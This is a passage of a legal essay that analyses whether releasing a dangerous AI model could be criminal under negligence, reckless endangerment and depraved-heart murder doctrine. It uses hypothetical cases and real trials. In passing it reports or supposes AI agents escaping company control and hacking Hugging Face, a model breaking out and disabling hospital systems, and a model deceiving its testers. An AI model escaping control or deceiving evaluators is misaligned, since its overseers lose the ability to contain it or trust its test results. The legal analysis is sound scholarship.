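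A company that fails this test has not necessarily committed a crime. If it refuses to spend $95 million to prevent an expected loss of $100 million, it is careless under Hand's formula, but few jurors would call that a gross deviation. Jurors might well call it one if the precaution cost $100,000.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, testified in December 2025 before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. With 8 billion people, Russell's limit equals 80 expected deaths a year. A 10% risk of extinction equals 800 million expected deaths. If that risk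 were spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk would be about a million times Russell's limit.

Other experts would accept far more risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his limit at 2%, or 160 million expected deaths, because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses this figure, which Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson's limit is two million times Russell's, although Russell's is an annual risk and Aaronson's covers the development of AI as a whole. Neither is a legal standard, and because experts disagree so widely, jurors would struggle to say what risk a law-abiding person would take.

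### What the formula leaves out

Hand's formula doesn't account for who benefits and who suffers. In surgery, the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit and agrees to both. In Case B, researchers, small businesses and the company's shareholders benefit from the release, but it endangers people who may never have heard of the company. Häggström accepts that a company cannot ask everyone on Earth for consent, since a single refusal would block any large project. He argues that the company should at least have democratic approval, which no AI company has obtained.

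The formula also treats an irreversible loss like any other. A barge owner can buy another barge, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate and would prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth. By that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, or 8,000 if only people alive today count. Häggström does not base his argument on such calculations, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by vast losses.

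A more practical problem is that nobody knows P. Russell testified that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates of extinction risk came from, and he described one as the expert's "best guess". Experts can be badly wrong even about machines they have designed. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons in 1954, but it yielded 15, and the fallout caused deaths and serious radiation exposure.

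Johnson writes in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* that courts routinely refer to the objective probability of harm, but most criminal law theorists doubt that there is such a thing. Johnson sides with the courts. For drunk driving, a court can at least look at how often drunk drivers crash, but there are no comparable records of catastrophes caused by advanced AI models.

### The taxi and the bridge

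Häggström's main argument, published in August 2025 when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, does not depend on a precise probability. In his example, a passenger is riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The impatient driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car.

1. The passenger should say no, because a 1% chance of four deaths is far too high a price for five minutes.
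2. Releasing a powerful new AI model is a similar choice. The company hopes for a benefit but risks a disaster that is many orders of magnitude larger.
3. The choices differ in three ways: nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, the stakes are much higher, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers.
4. All three differences give the AI company more reason to hold back.

Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger obligation to show restraint than the driver.

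Hardly anyone would let the driver jump. If the four people have 40 years left each, the jump takes an average of 1.6 years of life from them in total and saves them 20 minutes. The comparison with AI is more contentious because it works only if the chance of disaster is high enough to matter. Häggström agrees that a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would not be worth worrying about. He puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, and he thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before a release. He thinks their tests cannot show this, because testers cannot try every situation and a sufficiently clever model could deceive them. The fact that no such disaster followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 proves little about the risk, since 99 out of 100 jumps would also succeed.

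In a criminal court, the burden of proof would shift to the prosecution, which would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. Showing that nobody had ruled the danger out would not be enough. Häggström's argument therefore supports regulation much more strongly than it supports prosecution.

He also warns against judging each release separately. If each one carries a 2% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. A court that accepted a 2% risk as reasonable for each release would never find anyone at fault.

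### "The benefits are worth it"

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a fatal condition more than it resembles Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy as long as

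(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The simple model also compares only launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom lets the developer wait while safety research continues, he finds that waiting is often better if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years. In an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the paper leaves out other important factors.

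In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that Bostrom says nothing about consent, leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

The argument has a further weakness as a defence to a criminal charge. A company on trial would have released one particular product, and it could claim only the benefits of releasing it then rather than releasing a safer version later. Those benefits would still count, and a jury that ignored them would be judging only part of what the company did. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to stricter forms of civil liability for AI partly because it takes more account of the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer.

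### "Someone else would build it"

Häggström argues that this explains why AI companies take such risks but does not excuse them. He compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Criminal courts are unlikely to be more sympathetic, since a burglar is guilty even if he can prove that another burglar was on his way to the same house.

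A better version of the argument is that a careful company can make everyone safer by getting ahead of a careless one. That benefit could in principle justify a release, but the company would need evidence that releasing its system would stop its rival or make it more careful. The release could just as easily make the rival hurry. Häggström notes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Reasoning meant to keep AI in safe hands has thus helped to produce four competitors. Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described being in a race that the companies could not pull out of.

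The *Model Penal Code* has a separate defence for people who break the law to avoid a greater evil. Defendants who recklessly helped to create the emergency cannot use it against a charge of recklessness, which could rule it out for a company that helped to start the AI race.

The defence is much stronger if the rival has already acted. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, publishing another one may add very little risk.

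### "Everyone in the industry does it"

Following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee an acquittal. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand cited an 1843 case in which a schooner broke from her moorings in Provincetown Harbor in a gale and hit another ship. The judge held the schooner liable because her owners had left nobody on board, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom there. Hand also suggested that custom might settle some questions, such as whether an attendant had to stay on a barge overnight.

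Industry custom should carry more weight in a criminal trial than in a civil one, because it is hard to call conduct a gross deviation when every respectable competitor does the same. But jurors must compare the defendant with a law-abiding person, who may be more careful than the average AI company. The AI industry is also a poor guide to reasonable care, because it consists of a few companies in a race that some of their own leaders call dangerous. Evidence of custom is most useful to a company that can show why the common practice is safe, and it counts against a company that skipped tests its competitors routinely run.

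### Cases B and C

Suppose the managers in Case B thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would use their model to kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is again $100 million. They could have avoided most of the risk by offering the model as a hosted service and giving selected researchers deeper access. If this would have cost the public $10 million in lost benefits, they should have done it. If it would have cost $1 billion, the formula supports publication.

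A jury would have little evidence for either figure, but good evidence that the managers had a safer option, that they could not recall the model, and that many of the people they endangered stood to gain nothing. The risk was therefore probably unjustifiable, but it is less clear that it was substantial. A 1 in 10,000 chance is far below a fixed threshold of 5%, so an American prosecutor would have to rely on the sliding scale. The sixty deaths would not settle the matter, since the jury must judge the risk as it stood on the day of release.

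The managers' best argument against a finding of gross deviation would be that reputable competitors had published equally capable models after similar tests. Their case would be even stronger if an equally helpful model had already been available to download, or if they had removed the weapons material from the training data and outside experts had found that the model was no longer much use to an attacker. It would be much weaker if the engineers had proposed removing the material and the managers had refused because it would delay the launch by a week.

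In Case C, a one in a hundred chance of killing, say, 5,000 people is 50 expected deaths, valued at $500 million. Suppose the company could halve the risk by spending three months on a trial with a few hundred closely monitored customers. The trial would be worth $250 million, and the company should run it if it costs less than that. Most of the lost revenue would only be postponed, so the main loss would be that other customers went without the model for three months.

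On these figures, the release in Case C is more dangerous than the one in Case B, but the 1 in 100 estimate is only the judgment of five people relying on inconclusive tests. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million and halving it is worth only $2.5 million, which is probably less than the trial would cost.

The prosecutor would answer that the five employees believed their own estimates. A law-abiding person who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of killing thousands of people does not go ahead without trying to reduce that chance. If the five employees approved the release with no plan to reduce it, a jury could reasonably find a gross deviation from that standard. A jury would be much less likely to find one if they had shown their estimates to independent experts who examined the model and put the chance at one in a million.

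## Reckless endangerment: punishing danger when nobody is hurt

Six weeks after the release in Case C, the model has caused no deaths, so the company cannot be guilty of manslaughter or murder. It might still be guilty of reckless endangerment, because that offence is complete as soon as someone recklessly puts another person in danger of death or serious injury.

### Punishing a risk that came to nothing

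In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. The driver kills a pedestrian if one is there and harms nobody if the pavement is empty. He takes the same risk in both cases, and the outcome depends only on where somebody else was walking. If people deserve blame only for what they control, he deserves the same blame in both cases, and a court that punishes him only when someone dies is punishing him for bad luck.

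Under existing criminal codes, punishment depends heavily on luck. A New Yorker who recklessly kills someone faces up to 15 years in prison for second-degree manslaughter. If the same act happens to hurt nobody, the usual charge carries at most 364 days in jail.

Alexander and Ferzan think this gap is indefensible. *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, extends their view of recklessness to punishment. It argues that because a person's fault lies in the risks he believes he is taking, what happens next should not affect what he deserves. He can be culpable even if, unknown to him, there was no danger. They also hold that he does nothing punishable until he believes the risk has passed out of his control. A man who lights a long fuse is not yet culpable if he can still stamp it out. Publishing a model's weights plainly gives up that control, whereas a company that hosts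 its model could argue that it can still intervene. That argument would fail for any harm that happens faster than the company can notice it.

The philosopher R. A. Duff distinguishes attacks from endangerment (*Criminalizing Endangerment*, 2005). A man who shoots at someone and misses has failed in what he was trying to do, whereas a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has succeeded, because he was only trying to get home. Endangering people is wrong because of the harm that may follow, so it is natural to think the wrong is worse when the harm does follow. In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), Duff defends lighter sentences for failed attempts partly as a way of expressing relief that the harm did not happen. These arguments imply that a drunk driver who hurts no one should still be punished, but less severely than one who kills someone.

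There is also a practical reason to punish danger before it causes harm. An essay in Noema points out that ordinary damages are useless against catastrophes too large to insure, and argues that courts should hold AI developers liable for generating such risks, ideally after a smaller accident has revealed them. The essay is about tort law, but the point applies at least as well to prison, since there would be no courts to sentence anyone after human extinction.

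The main worry about a general endangerment offence is its breadth. Driving a car or keeping a swimming pool puts others in some danger, and a statute that only prohibits reckless endangerment gives prosecutors a lot of discretion. This is one reason to prefer narrower offences such as drunk driving, where everybody can find out the limit in advance.

### What the statutes require

Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison, to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. The prosecutor has to prove the conduct, the danger and the recklessness. If the defendant knowingly pointed a firearm at or towards someone, the jury may presume both danger and recklessness, even if he believed the gun was empty, but there is no similar presumption for software.

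New York has two degrees of the offence. The second degree, a misdemeanour, requires conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury. The first degree, a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison, requires a grave risk of death and circumstances showing "a depraved indifference to human life", a phrase that also appears in the state's murder statute. Neither degree includes wording like the Code's "may place", so the risk must have existed. Texas is stricter about timing and requires "imminent danger" of serious injury.

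The French offence, in article 223-1 of the Penal Code, is narrower still. The defendant must directly expose someone to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability by deliberately breaking a particular duty of care or safety that a statute or regulation imposes. Even serious carelessness is not enough without such a breach. A risk can count as immediate even if the harm would come much later. In 2017 France's highest court upheld a conviction over earthworks in Corsica that exposed people to asbestos dust, although any resulting cancer would take decades to appear. The maximum penalty for an individual is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

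Scotland has a broad common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. In *Khaliq v. HM Advocate* (1983), prosecutors charged two Glasgow shopkeepers with supplying children with glue in containers such as crisp packets, knowing they would inhale the fumes. The shopkeepers objected that no such crime existed and that the children chose to sniff the glue. The High Court allowed the charge. A developer who supplies a product knowing how some users will hurt themselves with it could face a similar argument, though these shopkeepers were catering to the dangerous use.

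England and Wales have no general offence of endangering another person. The closest thing is section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, which makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly create a risk of serious harm to the public. The offence carries up to ten years in prison, and a defendant who claims a reasonable excuse has to prove it. Prosecutors have used the section mainly against protesters, but its wording is not limited to them.

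Neither California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, nor US federal law has a general offence of reckless endangerment. Congress has instead passed laws against specific dangerous acts, such as aiming a laser at an aircraft or tampering with consumer products. Under the Clean Water Act, a person who knowingly breaks certain pollution rules, and who knows that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, faces up to 15 years in prison.

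### The claim that dangerous AI is already illegal

Knowingly building something that might kill vast numbers of people is not in itself a federal crime. Some people who fear that AI will kill everyone argue that it must already be a crime, and that governments could therefore stop AI development without passing any new law. The federal definition of terrorism mentions "acts dangerous to human life", but it covers only acts that already break the criminal law and appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. A company that builds AI to sell subscriptions has no such intention.

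The claim is more plausible in states with a general offence. Its supporters compare AI developers to a driver who flees the police with an unwilling passenger, a man who fires a gun towards a place where people might be, and a builder who uses substandard materials in a bridge. The bridge is the best comparison, because the builder is making something useful and wants it to stay up. But engineers know how much weight a beam of poor steel can carry and have codes for building bridges, while nobody has equivalent figures for a frontier model.

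Even writers sympathetic to this argument concede that American courts prefer to punish conduct resembling something that has killed people before. Supporters answer that chatbots have already contributed to suicides and killings, and Florida's Attorney General has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a user who killed two people at Florida State University. Those deaths would help a prosecutor in Case A, who could charge endangerment on the day of the launch without waiting for the 26-year-old man to die. They would help much less in a case about extinction, because a chatbot's tendency to encourage suicide is weak evidence that a model could escape human control.

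### Was there any danger?

An estimate of one in a hundred can mean two things. The employees in Case C may think the model is definitely capable of causing a catastrophe and has a 1% chance of doing so. Or they may think it is almost certainly harmless, with a 1% chance that it has a lethal ability their tests missed. On the second reading, the model is like a gun that is 99% likely to be empty.

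Some courts would acquit a man who pointed an empty gun. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania court held that the offence requires actual danger, not merely the fear of it. Pennsylvania had adopted the Code's definition of the offence but left out the presumption about firearms. A prosecutor there would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the model was dangerous, and could hardly do so with a document in which the company's own staff put the chance of that at 1%.

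The best reply is that this argument would make any risk disappear. Once the cylinder of a revolver stops spinning, the chamber under the hammer is either loaded or empty, but no judge would call a game of Russian roulette safe because the chamber turned out to be empty. "Danger" has to mean danger given what people could have known at the time. The Code's words "may place" support this reading. So does *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), an English case under a statute that requires businesses not to expose the public to risks they can reasonably avoid. The museum's cooling system contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction without proof that anyone outside had breathed them in, holding that a possibility of danger was enough.

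Canadian judges went further in *R. v. Thornton*. A man who knew he had HIV gave blood to the Red Cross, whose screening caught the infected blood before anyone received it. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for common nuisance in 1991, reasoning that when the potential harm is catastrophic, even a slight risk endangers the public. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1993. A prosecutor in Case C would want to make an argument close to the Court of Appeal's. But Thornton's blood really was infected and the museum's water really did contain bacteria, so the only doubt was whether anyone would be harmed.

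Prosecutors would therefore want evidence that a particular model has dangerous abilities or habits, and they may soon have more of it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, as YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports. A company that released a model after watching it escape dozens of times could not easily call the danger hypothetical. It could still argue that the danger was of hacking, while endangerment statutes require a danger of death or serious injury. A prosecutor would need to show that the hacking could kill or seriously injure someone, for instance because the agents could reach hospital systems.

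### Must the people in danger be identifiable?

In *Commonwealth v. Kamenar* (1986), another Pennsylvania court overturned the endangerment conviction of a man who had fired a gun into a wooded hillside, because there was no evidence that he had put anybody at risk. A defence lawyer in Case C could similarly ask who exactly was put at risk. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 5,000 of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 160 million, which is too small for anyone to notice.

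But this argument would excuse almost anyone who spreads a danger widely enough. Suppose a man puts one bottle of poisoned painkillers among 100 million others. Each buyer's risk is tiny, but somebody will probably die. The statutes refer to "another person", which can be whoever turns out to be unlucky, and Thornton could not have named the patient who might have received his blood. The hillside is different because there may have been nobody there. A hosted AI service has millions of users, and the people a catastrophe might kill certainly exist.

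Under the Code, reckless endangerment is a misdemeanour with the same maximum sentence whether one person or a whole continent is at risk. A prosecutor could bring several counts, but a statute designed for people firing guns in bars plainly does not fit a danger of this size.

### Forecasts as evidence

There is no agreed number of experts who must consider an activity dangerous before a court may do so, and no endangerment statute sets one. A judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. Federal judges consider, among other things, whether the expert's method can be tested and what its error rate is. Methods for forecasting human extinction are hard to test, and their error rates are hard to estimate.

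Whether a court allows testimony about AI causing human extinction depends on the case. In 2026, before Stuart Russell testified for Elon Musk in the lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge ruled that he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). That trial centred on OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, as SecurityWeek explains, so the jury did not need to know whether AI might kill everyone. In a prosecution for endangerment, the jury would have to decide that sort of question, so excluding the subject altogether would be much harder to justify.

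Getting the evidence in front of a jury would not be enough. Some experts would put the risk at 10% and others would call it science fiction, which would seem to leave reasonable doubt. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the AI commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about a civil lawsuit against five AI companies. Hetzscholdt finds credible evidence that AI systems have got round safety controls, but considers the claims about existential threats speculative.

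The prosecution's best answer is that it only has to prove there was a substantial risk, not that the catastrophe would have happened. Jurors torn between a 1% and a 5% chance of thousands of deaths can still be sure that the risk was substantial, provided that 1% is enough. They would have a reasonable doubt only if the true figure might be too low to count. The prosecution can also use the defendants' own words. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Noema notes. Such statements are much better evidence of awareness than of danger, because a person can sincerely fear something harmless.

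### Who can bring a prosecution

In the United States, the decision to prosecute belongs almost entirely to public prosecutors. The Supreme Court held in *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973) that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. Campaigners who think AI companies are committing a crime can write to a district attorney, but they cannot force a charge.

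Nonprofits have gone to the civil courts instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Its complaint relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, a computer-crime statute that also allows civil claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint also cites a new state law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Six weeks later, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) reports that they want a court to freeze frontier AI development. A freeze would reduce the danger more than a year in prison for one executive would, and the nonprofits do not have to prove their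 case beyond a reasonable doubt to get one.

Still, the United States has more than 2,000 local prosecutors, most of them elected, and a single one could bring a test case. A New York prosecutor could try to charge a Californian company whose chatbot serves New Yorkers, but would have to show that enough of the offence took place in New York. Private citizens have more power elsewhere. In England almost anyone can start a prosecution, although the Director of Public Prosecutions can take it over and stop it. In France a person who claims to be the victim of an offence can ask an investigating judge to open a case.

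### The protesters' defence

A San Francisco jury has already heard about the dangers of AI in the criminal trial of a protester. On 22 February 2025, several members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on AI development, chained and locked the front door of an OpenAI office and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters, who included a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, refused.

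Kaufmyn planned to rely on necessity, California's counterpart to the greater-evil defence in the *Model Penal Code*. Stop AI had announced the same defence for two other members, on the ground that OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who claims necessity must show that:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm;
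2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid;
4. she believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
5. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to give evidence about the danger, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Russell testified for her. The jury convicted her on all four counts in 2026. Jurors were not persuaded that her fears justified breaking the law, according to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet. Her lawyer said the judge later dismissed one count, interfering with a business, because of First Amendment concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, according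 to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began her term on 14 August, and IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest.

The verdict is weak evidence about whether OpenAI is endangering anyone. A juror could accept everything Russell said and still think that Kaufmyn had legal alternatives, such as standing on the sidewalk, or that locking one door for a morning would not prevent extinction. Necessity is in one way easier to prove than endangerment, because a defendant in California only has to show that her defense is more likely than not to be true. But she must also show that there was an emergency and that her act was a sensible response to it, which a prosecutor charging a developer would not have to do.

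English climate trials have been just as uninformative about the underlying danger. The judge in a trial over paint sprayed at Heathrow Airport ruled out necessity as a defence, The Canary reports. Six health workers who cracked a bank's windows also lost all their legal defences before their first trial, but a second jury unanimously acquitted them in February 2026, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*. Neither the judge's decision nor the acquittal was a ruling on climate science.

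The physicist Max Tegmark called Kaufmyn's trial farcical because she went to jail while AI chief executives who say their products might cause human extinction did not (Holdo, 2026, *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*). The difference follows from California law, which prohibits refusing to leave private property but has no statute against recklessly endangering the public in general. Nobody disputed that Kaufmyn had refused to leave. The AI researcher David Krueger told her supporters that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". In a state with the Code's presumption, a prosecutor would hardly need an expert witness to prove the danger if the gun were real.

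### Case C

Suppose first that the company in Case C is based in a state that has adopted section 211.2 word for word. The release is clearly conduct, and a jury could find the five employees reckless if they had no plan to reduce the risk they had estimated. Because the tests were inconclusive, the prosecutor would have to persuade the jury that releasing a model of unknown safety "may place" people in danger. The section's wording allows that reading, so a conviction is possible, but it would be the first of its kind, and the maximum sentence would be a year.

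A New York prosecutor would probably lose, because she would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the release created a substantial risk, and five guesses and some inconclusive tests are not enough. The felony charge would be hopeless, because it also requires a grave risk of death and depraved indifference. French law requires the deliberate breach of a specific safety rule, and on these facts there is none. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but that duty leaves so much to the developer's judgment that it may not be specific enough. The wording of the English public nuisance offence fits the case best, since the risk need not be substantial, though an English judge might well doubt that Parliament meant the offence to cover a product launch.

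A few changes to the facts would greatly strengthen or weaken the case for prosecution. Suppose that during the three months of internal use, the model had broken out of the company's systems and disabled a hospital's computers for an hour, and the company had released it without finding out why. The danger would then be real and documented, and even the New York misdemeanour charge would be strong. The French charge would become realistic if a regulation required a particular containment test before release and the managers had knowingly skipped it. If the employees had made their estimates a week after the launch, the release itself would not have been reckless on that evidence, and the prosecutor would have to rely on the company's decision to keep the service running.

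## Firing a gun into a crowd: extreme recklessness as murder

Reckless endangerment is usually a minor offence. But if someone dies as a result, extreme recklessness can make the defendant guilty of murder even though he never wanted to hurt anyone. The standard example is firing a gun into a crowd, and some critics of the AI companies think that releasing a dangerous model is much the same.

### How an unintended killing becomes murder

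Common-law judges defined murder as killing with "malice aforethought", though a murderer need not feel any ill will or plan anything. Malice came to include intent to kill, intent to cause serious injury, and recklessness so callous that judges thought it as wicked as intent. Lawyers call a killing of the last kind extreme-indifference or depraved-heart murder. California's Penal Code still refers to an "abandoned and malignant heart". In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the Supreme Court of California warned that this wording may lead jurors to convict a defendant for having a despicable character, when they should be asking what risk he knew he was taking.

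The *Model Penal Code* does not use the word malice. Under section 210.2(1)(b), a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The prosecutor first has to prove ordinary recklessness. The jury then decides whether the recklessness was bad enough to treat like killing on purpose or knowingly. If it was not, the crime is manslaughter. The drafters did not think they could define that degree of recklessness any further.

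Firing into a crowd illustrates extreme recklessness well because the gunman has no target and cannot be sure he will hit anyone, but he also has no decent reason to shoot and relies entirely on luck to avoid a death. Judges often mention the example in passing. *Com. v. Myers*, a Pennsylvania case, cites a 1922 remark about it that was not necessary to the earlier court's decision. In *People v. Suarez* (2005), New York's highest court listed several similar acts, including poisoning a well, leaving a time bomb in a public place and opening the lion's cage at the zoo.

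A gunman who fires into a crowd can be guilty of murder without knowing who is in it. In *People v. Taylor* (2004), a man had killed a pregnant woman without knowing she was pregnant. The Supreme Court of California held that he could also be guilty of murdering the fetus, because he knew he was endangering life and did not have to know whose life it was.

Some jurisdictions set a different threshold for murder. Virginia courts hold that negligence, however gross, cannot amount to malice, and they require a wilful or purposeful act that is likely to cause death or great bodily harm. In England, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. An English jury could find that a gunman intended to hit someone if he knew that he was virtually certain to do so, but a killing that is only reckless can be no more than manslaughter. Nobody at the companies in Cases A and B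 could be guilty of murder in England, because none of them intended any injury, but the man who built the weapon in Case B could be.

### Three pulls of the trigger

In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), 17-year-old James Malone was staying with the family of 13-year-old William Long. Malone had taken a revolver from his uncle's home, and Long had found a cartridge in his father's room. Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker", and Long replied, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. It fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. According to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a jury convicted Malone of second-degree murder and the judge sentenced him to five to ten years.

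Malone said that Long was his friend and that he had not expected the gun to go off. According to Casebriefs, he testified that he had put the cartridge in the chamber just to the right of the firing chamber. On appeal, he argued that he was guilty only of manslaughter.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction. According to Studybuddy Pro's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, the revolver had five chambers and Malone pulled the trigger three times, so the judges considered the result "at least sixty percent certain". That figure assumes he did not spin the cylinder between pulls. If he had spun it each time, the chance of a shot would have been 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%. The court did not suggest that a single pull, with a 20% chance of a shot, would have been a lesser crime.

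The judges' test was whether Malone had committed an act of gross recklessness from which "he must reasonably anticipate that death to another is likely to result". In *Commonwealth v. Lovely* (1970), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania later quoted their explanation that malice can consist of doing an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others".

The 60% was the chance an outsider would calculate. Malone said he thought he knew where the cartridge was, which would have made the chance seem close to zero to him. If a jury believed him, he could not be guilty of this kind of murder under the *Model Penal Code*, because he would not have been conscious of a substantial risk. The phrase "must reasonably anticipate" is less favorable to him because it suggests that he should have known of the risk. The Code's test would therefore be better for an executive who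 insists that he thought the safeguards would hold.

### Bane and Hera

Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, were lawyers who met a prisoner through their work and became involved in the dog-breeding business he was trying to run. In 2000 they moved two of the dogs into their sixth-floor flat in San Francisco. Bane weighed 150 pounds and Hera 130, and both were Presa Canarios, a breed used for fighting. The woman who had kept the dogs told Knoller that they had killed her sheep. A vet wrote to Knoller that the dogs were untrained and would be "a liability in any household".

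Over the next nine months, the dogs ran out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. They bit a neighbour, lunged at a pregnant woman's stomach and came within a foot of a six-year-old boy. Bane bit Noel's finger so badly that he needed surgery. One of the dogs bit Diane Whipple, who lived across the lobby, on the hand. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane.

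On 26 January 2001 Knoller took Bane to the roof on a leash but without a muzzle. On the way back Bane dragged her across the lobby to Whipple's door and killed Whipple, who had just come home. Knoller testified that she had thrown herself on top of Whipple to protect her. She said she could not have imagined that such a gentle dog would do this.

The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and three courts then disagreed about what she had to have known to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought her conduct despicable but believed her when she said she had no idea that Bane could kill. He ordered a new trial on the murder charge because she had not known of a high probability of death. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that she only had to be aware of a risk of serious injury.

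The Supreme Court of California thought that the trial judge had set the standard for murder too high and the Court of Appeal had set it too low. It held that a defendant must know that her conduct endangers another person's life and must consciously disregard that danger. It sent the case back, and in 2008 another judge reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced Knoller to 15 years to life.

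The test also requires that the natural consequences of the act be dangerous to life. SCOCAL, Stanford's database of California Supreme Court decisions, lists this physical component separately. The trial judge had taken "high probability" from an older version of the test, where the phrase described the act, not the defendant's knowledge. In *People v. Reyes* (2023), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the act must carry a high degree of probability of death, and that a vague or speculative danger is not enough. A California prosecutor must therefore prove that the act was very dangerous, but not that the defendant knew how dangerous it was.

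The trial judge was also troubled that prosecutors had charged Noel only with manslaughter. He thought Noel was more to blame than Knoller, his wife, because Noel had left her alone with a dog he knew she could not control. The Supreme Court replied that the immediate cause of the death was Knoller's decision to take the dog out. By the same reasoning, an executive who approves a dangerous release is a more natural defendant than a colleague who knew as much but did not make the decision.

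### The developer as gunman

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer knows that its model endangers people's lives.
2. It exposes strangers to the danger without asking them.
3. It goes ahead anyway, for private gain.
4. A man who knowingly fires into a crowd for private gain is guilty of murder if he kills someone.
5. If the model kills someone, the developer is guilty of murder too.

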